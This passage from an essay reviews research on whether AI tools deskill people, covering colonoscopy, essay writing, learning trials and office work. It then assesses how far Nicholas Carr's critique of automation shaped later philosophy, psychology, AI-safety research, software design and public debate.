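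A larger test in Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped the AI would teach the doctors something lasting, but they found no sign of that either.

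The Norwegian results make a lasting fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different things and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. If so, the effect may fade once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring about skill but less so about emergencies, because Carr's pilots have to take over while they are still used to the machine, as the Polish doctors did, and with much less warning.

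A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that work, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors tend to change over three years, and ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill.

### Essays and office work

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of chatbots and thinking, and also one of the weakest. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person did this three times while electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and struggled to quote from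 essays they had just written. In a fourth session, which only 18 people completed, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it and still showed signs of what Kosmyna and colleagues call "under-engagement".

In a comment on *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They could not tell how the researchers had corrected for the very large number of statistical tests, and they found that the paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages. They add that weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. On the project's website, Kosmyna and Hauptmann themselves describe the findings as preliminary.

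The brain recordings, like the UCLA study that Lehrer cited, don't show whether a change in brain activity is good or bad. Lehrer interpreted extra activity as healthy exercise, Carr interpreted it as distraction, and Kosmyna and colleagues interpret weaker connectivity as a sign of harm. Nobody can tell who is right without a test of what people can do afterwards. The chatbot users' difficulty quoting their essays is better evidence, but it is hardly surprising if the chatbot supplied the sentences, and it concerns memory of one essay rather than the ability to write. The quoting results also count against Carr's earlier book because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, the search-engine group could quote their essays as well as the group with no tools.

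Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe how they used it. In the 936 usable examples, people who had more confidence in the AI for a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while people with more confidence in themselves were more likely to. Participants also described spending less effort on producing work and more on checking and steering what the AI produced, which is the shift from operator to monitor that Carr described, in an office setting.

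This looks like automation complacency, but the survey can't establish it. Participants reported on their own thinking, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Participants often skipped critical thinking on tasks they considered unimportant, which may have been sensible. Lee and colleagues make no claim about cause, and they didn't measure whether the work was worse or how well people performed unaided.

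### Learning with AI

Carr's remark about the B student turning into a C student is easier to test, and several experiments have now done so. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects many of them. The closest match is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A second group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

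Adults with established careers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant. According to Fan, those with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI while staying engaged with the problem tended to learn more than those who delegated it. But the engineers chose how to work, so the more engaged ones may have been keener to learn. Because the library was new to everyone, the study does not show whether using AI makes engineers forget what they already know.

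Other trials have produced conflicting results on the overall effect. Fan reports that Liu and colleagues studied 1,222 participants and found that AI improved immediate performance but harmed unaided performance later, mostly among people who asked for solutions. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found instead that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, and that most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked the assistant for explanations did best, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone. Carr's prediction about the B student therefore holds for some ways of using AI but not others.

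People may not notice whether AI help is weakening their skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the final phase, those who had requested it solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI use may not have caused the gap. But the scores of those who used AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A teacher or employer who sees only assisted work will therefore overestimate what a person can do unassisted.

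Fan cites an analysis that seems to show a similar pattern on a much larger scale, in 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform after the release of ChatGPT. Students spent less time on problems that AI could solve and did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, while their unsupervised scores rose.

Motivation, or selection for it, may explain some of the variation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Those contests forbid AI, so people who had let it replace their practice would have found it hard to qualify. The study is observational, but it suggests that the prospect of a test without AI gives people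 a reason to use AI well beforehand.

Carr's preferred design, in which software criticises a person's own attempt, also has some support. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved substantially on most measures. But making people do more of the thinking doesn't always help. When Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester, those who received direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. Many novices didn't know what to do with the prompts.

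## How far did Carr influence research and public debate?

Carr influenced a researcher, designer or commentator only if that person took up his claims, wording or examples, whether to endorse or dispute them. An experiment can support his preferred kind of software without having been inspired by him. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because Carr took most of his argument about automation from Bainbridge, Parasuraman and other researchers, whom people can read without reading him. A citation is better evidence, though a passing mention counts for much less than a detailed discussion of his work.

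### Philosophy

Carr's influence is easiest to see in philosophy. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), John Danaher examined objections to people running their lives with programs such as Siri and Cortana. He attributed one objection, that such assistants lead to "cognitive degeneration", to *The Glass Cage*, and gave it its own section. He knew that people often ridicule critics like Carr by citing Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory. Danaher thought this was too quick, because AI may change thinking in different ways from writing, and because Socrates looks wrong only in hindsight.

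Carr introduces his argument by way of an opponent, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. Danaher turns Whitehead's remark into a case for AI assistants:

1. Mental labour is difficult and finite, so thinking about trivial matters leaves less room for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think the important thoughts.
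3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. AI assistants reduce the mental labour that people spend on trivial matters.
5. So it would be good to hand more mental operations to AI assistants.

On Danaher's reading, Carr rejects the step to the conclusion, which assumes that people will use the effort they save for better thoughts and will still be able to think them. But if the generation effect holds, a tool that removes effort should weaken memory and understanding. People who rely heavily on assistants would then lose the ability that the assistants were supposed to free up. Their lives would get worse, because deep thinking is rewarding in itself and useful for solving problems. As evidence, Danaher repeats Carr's example of van Nimwegen's puzzle, but he mixes up the two groups, so the assisted players seem to win in the long run.

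Danaher grants that people probably do get worse at tasks they hand over, but he denies that this is always bad. Now that his bank automatically sorts his spending and suggests budgets, he saves more each month, though he no longer tries to track his spending in his head. He argues that to object to AI assistants in general, Carr must show either that the damage spreads beyond the task itself or that it destroys some especially valuable ability. The banking example makes handing over tasks look easier to defend than it is, because Danaher had tried to budget several times and failed, so he had little skill to lose.

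Danaher then strengthens Carr's case using Carr's earlier work on the internet. If people are already constantly distracted, and distraction makes it harder to concentrate even when they need to, AI assistants could add to a wider decline. Danaher takes this argument seriously but gives three reasons why it isn't decisive.

Danaher argues that people value many tasks only for their results. If a machine delivers the result, its user loses little unless the machine becomes unavailable, and Danaher thinks total disconnection is now rare enough that keeping up the skill may be wasted effort. That is plausible for a household budget. It would be a poor rule for flying, where a brief disconnection can be fatal, but Danaher discusses only personal uses of AI.

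He also thinks Carr overlooks how scarcity affects thinking. Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir found that people who are short of money, food or time concentrate on what they lack and have less capacity left for anything else. In one study, poverty was associated with a deficit of up to 15 IQ points. An assistant that took over some of the burden might therefore help such people think, although he offers no test of this. The argument gives some support to Morozov's complaint that many people automate because they lack time.

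Finally, Danaher comes closest to Carr on thinking that is worth doing for its own sake. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight. His closing guidance is a little stricter: people should keep up their own abilities if a task's main value is intrinsic "and/or" they run a high risk of losing access to the assistant. Otherwise, he suggests, the loss may not matter. He thinks Carr's concern is strongest for close relationships, where a message to a partner may matter because the sender was thinking of them at that moment.

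Danaher rejects Carr's general conclusion but keeps a conditional version of it. Carr still influenced the argument, since he supplied the claim under discussion and the main example, and Danaher was arguing against him.

Danaher also finds Carr's position paradoxical, because Carr accepts that a practised driver does many things without thinking but objects when a device does them instead. Two authors replied to Danaher in 2020 that inner habits are essential to people's sense of autonomy, while handing tasks to a device is not. They cited Carr for the worry that GPS weakens navigation skills. Carr could add that drivers acquire their habits through practice, which a self-driving car does not require of its owner.

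### Psychology

In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues echo the title of Carr's 2008 essay and use the essay to introduce cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce mental work. They say his "famous article" captures a fear with a long history, which credits him with expressing the fear well but not with discovering anything. They link to the essay in their text but leave it out of their numbered references, which include a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and others on levels of automation.

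Cash and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, and basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people who hand all the work to AI to learn less and forget more, because people acquire and keep skills through practice. They rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which they read as a likely case of skill decay, but they don't discuss the other explanations for its results.

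Cash and colleagues think basic abilities may be more resilient. Training people on a mental task usually makes them better at that task but not at thinking in general, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to change. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because an ability that is hard to raise might still be easy to lower. They acknowledge that schooling seems to improve basic abilities modestly, and leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

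They also think the effect depends on how people use AI. A student might let it submit the answer, read its solution, ask it to explain, or just ask for a hint about where to start. Each leaves the student a different amount of work. They conclude that it is far too early to be certain about the long-term effects.

This verdict fits Carr's book better than his essay. The failing concentration he described in 2008 is closer to the loss of a basic ability, while *The Glass Cage* is mostly about skills. Cash and colleagues therefore share the book's main claim, but they cite the essay instead, even though they partly doubt the fear it expresses. They also describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic with either AI or Google and then wrote advice for a friend. Readers rated the AI users' advice as less helpful than the advice from people who had used Google, the technology named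 in the title of Carr's essay.

### AI safety and human-computer research

Carr is less prominent in the reference lists of research on AI safety and human-computer interaction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) do cite him, along with Bainbridge and Parasuraman, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction, erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. For example, users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

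This is very close to Carr's account of how operators become monitors. But Mitchell and colleagues take the central idea from Bainbridge, and name a section after her "irony of automation". They also cite Parasuraman on complacency, among other things. They cite *The Glass Cage* once, alongside a history of control systems by David Mindell, to support a remark that the history of technology offers warnings about people being pushed out of oversight, and their argument doesn't depend on that citation.

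*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) also builds on Bainbridge but cites neither Carr nor Parasuraman. It discusses the substitution myth at length and credits the term to a 2002 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods.

Chalkidis and Søgaard cite none of the three, although deskilling is one of their two main subjects. They propose that chatbots give "critical AI feedback", asking questions that make users reflect instead of immediately giving long answers. They instructed DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese chatbot, to do this. When asked for a recipe, it asked the user questions instead of giving its usual long answer. Carr would probably approve, but Chalkidis and Søgaard present the term as their own, and nothing in their paper suggests that they got the idea from him.

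The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), matters more for policy. Governments commissioned the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its passages on critical thinking and automation bias discuss much of what Carr discussed, without citing him or Bainbridge. They cite a 2010 article by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, apparently the one Carr quoted against the substitution myth. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on AI. These partly resemble the autopilot Carr recommends, but the source cited for them is a 2024 workshop paper.

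These researchers may have read Carr without citing him. Academics usually cite whoever made a finding, not the journalist who publicised it, and some of these researchers may have first heard of Bainbridge from Carr. Four works are also a small sample. Still, they show that researchers can reach Carr's conclusions, and even something like his remedies, through the older literature alone.

Warnings about deskilling had little influence on much of AI development, whether they came from Carr, Bainbridge or Parasuraman. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and other documents that seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between 2022 and 2025. They found that the developers gave far less attention to deskilling than to hate speech, dangerous content or false information.

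### Software design

Bulajewski makes the boldest claim for Carr's practical influence. He writes that *The Shallows* and related work by others led software developers to create tools that cut off the internet, silence notifications or block social media. He also mentions the full-screen mode that Apple introduced in 2011, which hides other windows and distracting parts of the display.

The evidence that Carr prompted developers to build tools against distraction is weak. Bulajewski names no developer who had read Carr and gives no source, and he shares the credit among several unnamed authors. Apple's full-screen mode came out a year after *The Shallows*, but that doesn't show that the book influenced it. Developers had their own reasons to build such tools, since they also work at computers and get distracted. A statement from even one of them that Carr had prompted the work would be stronger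 evidence than the dates.

Bulajewski had hopes for *The Glass Cage* too. He imagined a spell checker that taught spelling rules or let users try to correct their own mistakes, and a GPS device that improved their sense of direction. But he saw that designers might resist, because human-centred design as they practise it removes the effort Carr wants to keep.

Bulajewski tests their approach on the video games that Carr admires. If the player's goal is to finish the game, a designer who removed every obstacle would leave nothing to play. This shows that effort can be part of what people want from a piece of software, but not that they want it from all software. Someone who is late for a train, for example, wants a map that is easy to use.

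The objection also weakens Carr's account of why designers make things too easy. Carr blames a technology-centred outlook that distrusts people, but Bulajewski replies that a designer may just not want to inconvenience users. Bulajewski quotes David Woods, a human factors researcher: "The road to technology-centered systems is paved with human-centered intentions." Designers who already call their work human-centred can therefore adopt Carr's phrase without changing how they work.

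A decade later, Bulajewski's profession still seemed attracted to the promise Carr had criticised. Shukla and colleagues collected more than 120 articles by user-experience designers, 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments from about three years of discussion of AI. Many designers expected AI to take over routine tasks and free them for strategic and creative work, which is the substitution myth applied to their own jobs. They also insisted that human judgement would remain necessary, and some doubted that AI saved time once they had checked its output. Shukla and colleagues couldn't tell how many knew the history of automation. The designers were also discussing the tools they use, not the products they make, so this is only indirect evidence that Carr failed to change how they design.

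### Public debate

Bulajewski makes a more modest claim that is easier to believe. Carr wrote two bestselling books about human-computer interaction, a fairly obscure subject, and Bulajewski thinks that public attention makes it a little easier for designers to defend their work inside technology companies. Carr could have this effect without original findings because his books were widely read.

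Some commentators on AI still draw on Carr. In a 2025 interview, Leake applied Carr's earlier work on friction to AI and writing, and Jim Nielsen discussed Carr's 2025 essay on automated learning in his notes. Both writers took ideas from Carr and named him, so both count as examples of his influence. But one interview and one blogger's notes can't show how many people share his view, or whether he changed anyone's mind.

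In a 2026 article for their journal's "Science & Society" section, Cash and colleagues borrowed Carr's question, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" Writers can easily reuse it by replacing Google with the latest technology. But the question is blunt, and Cash and colleagues had to separate skills from basic abilities before they could begin to answer it.
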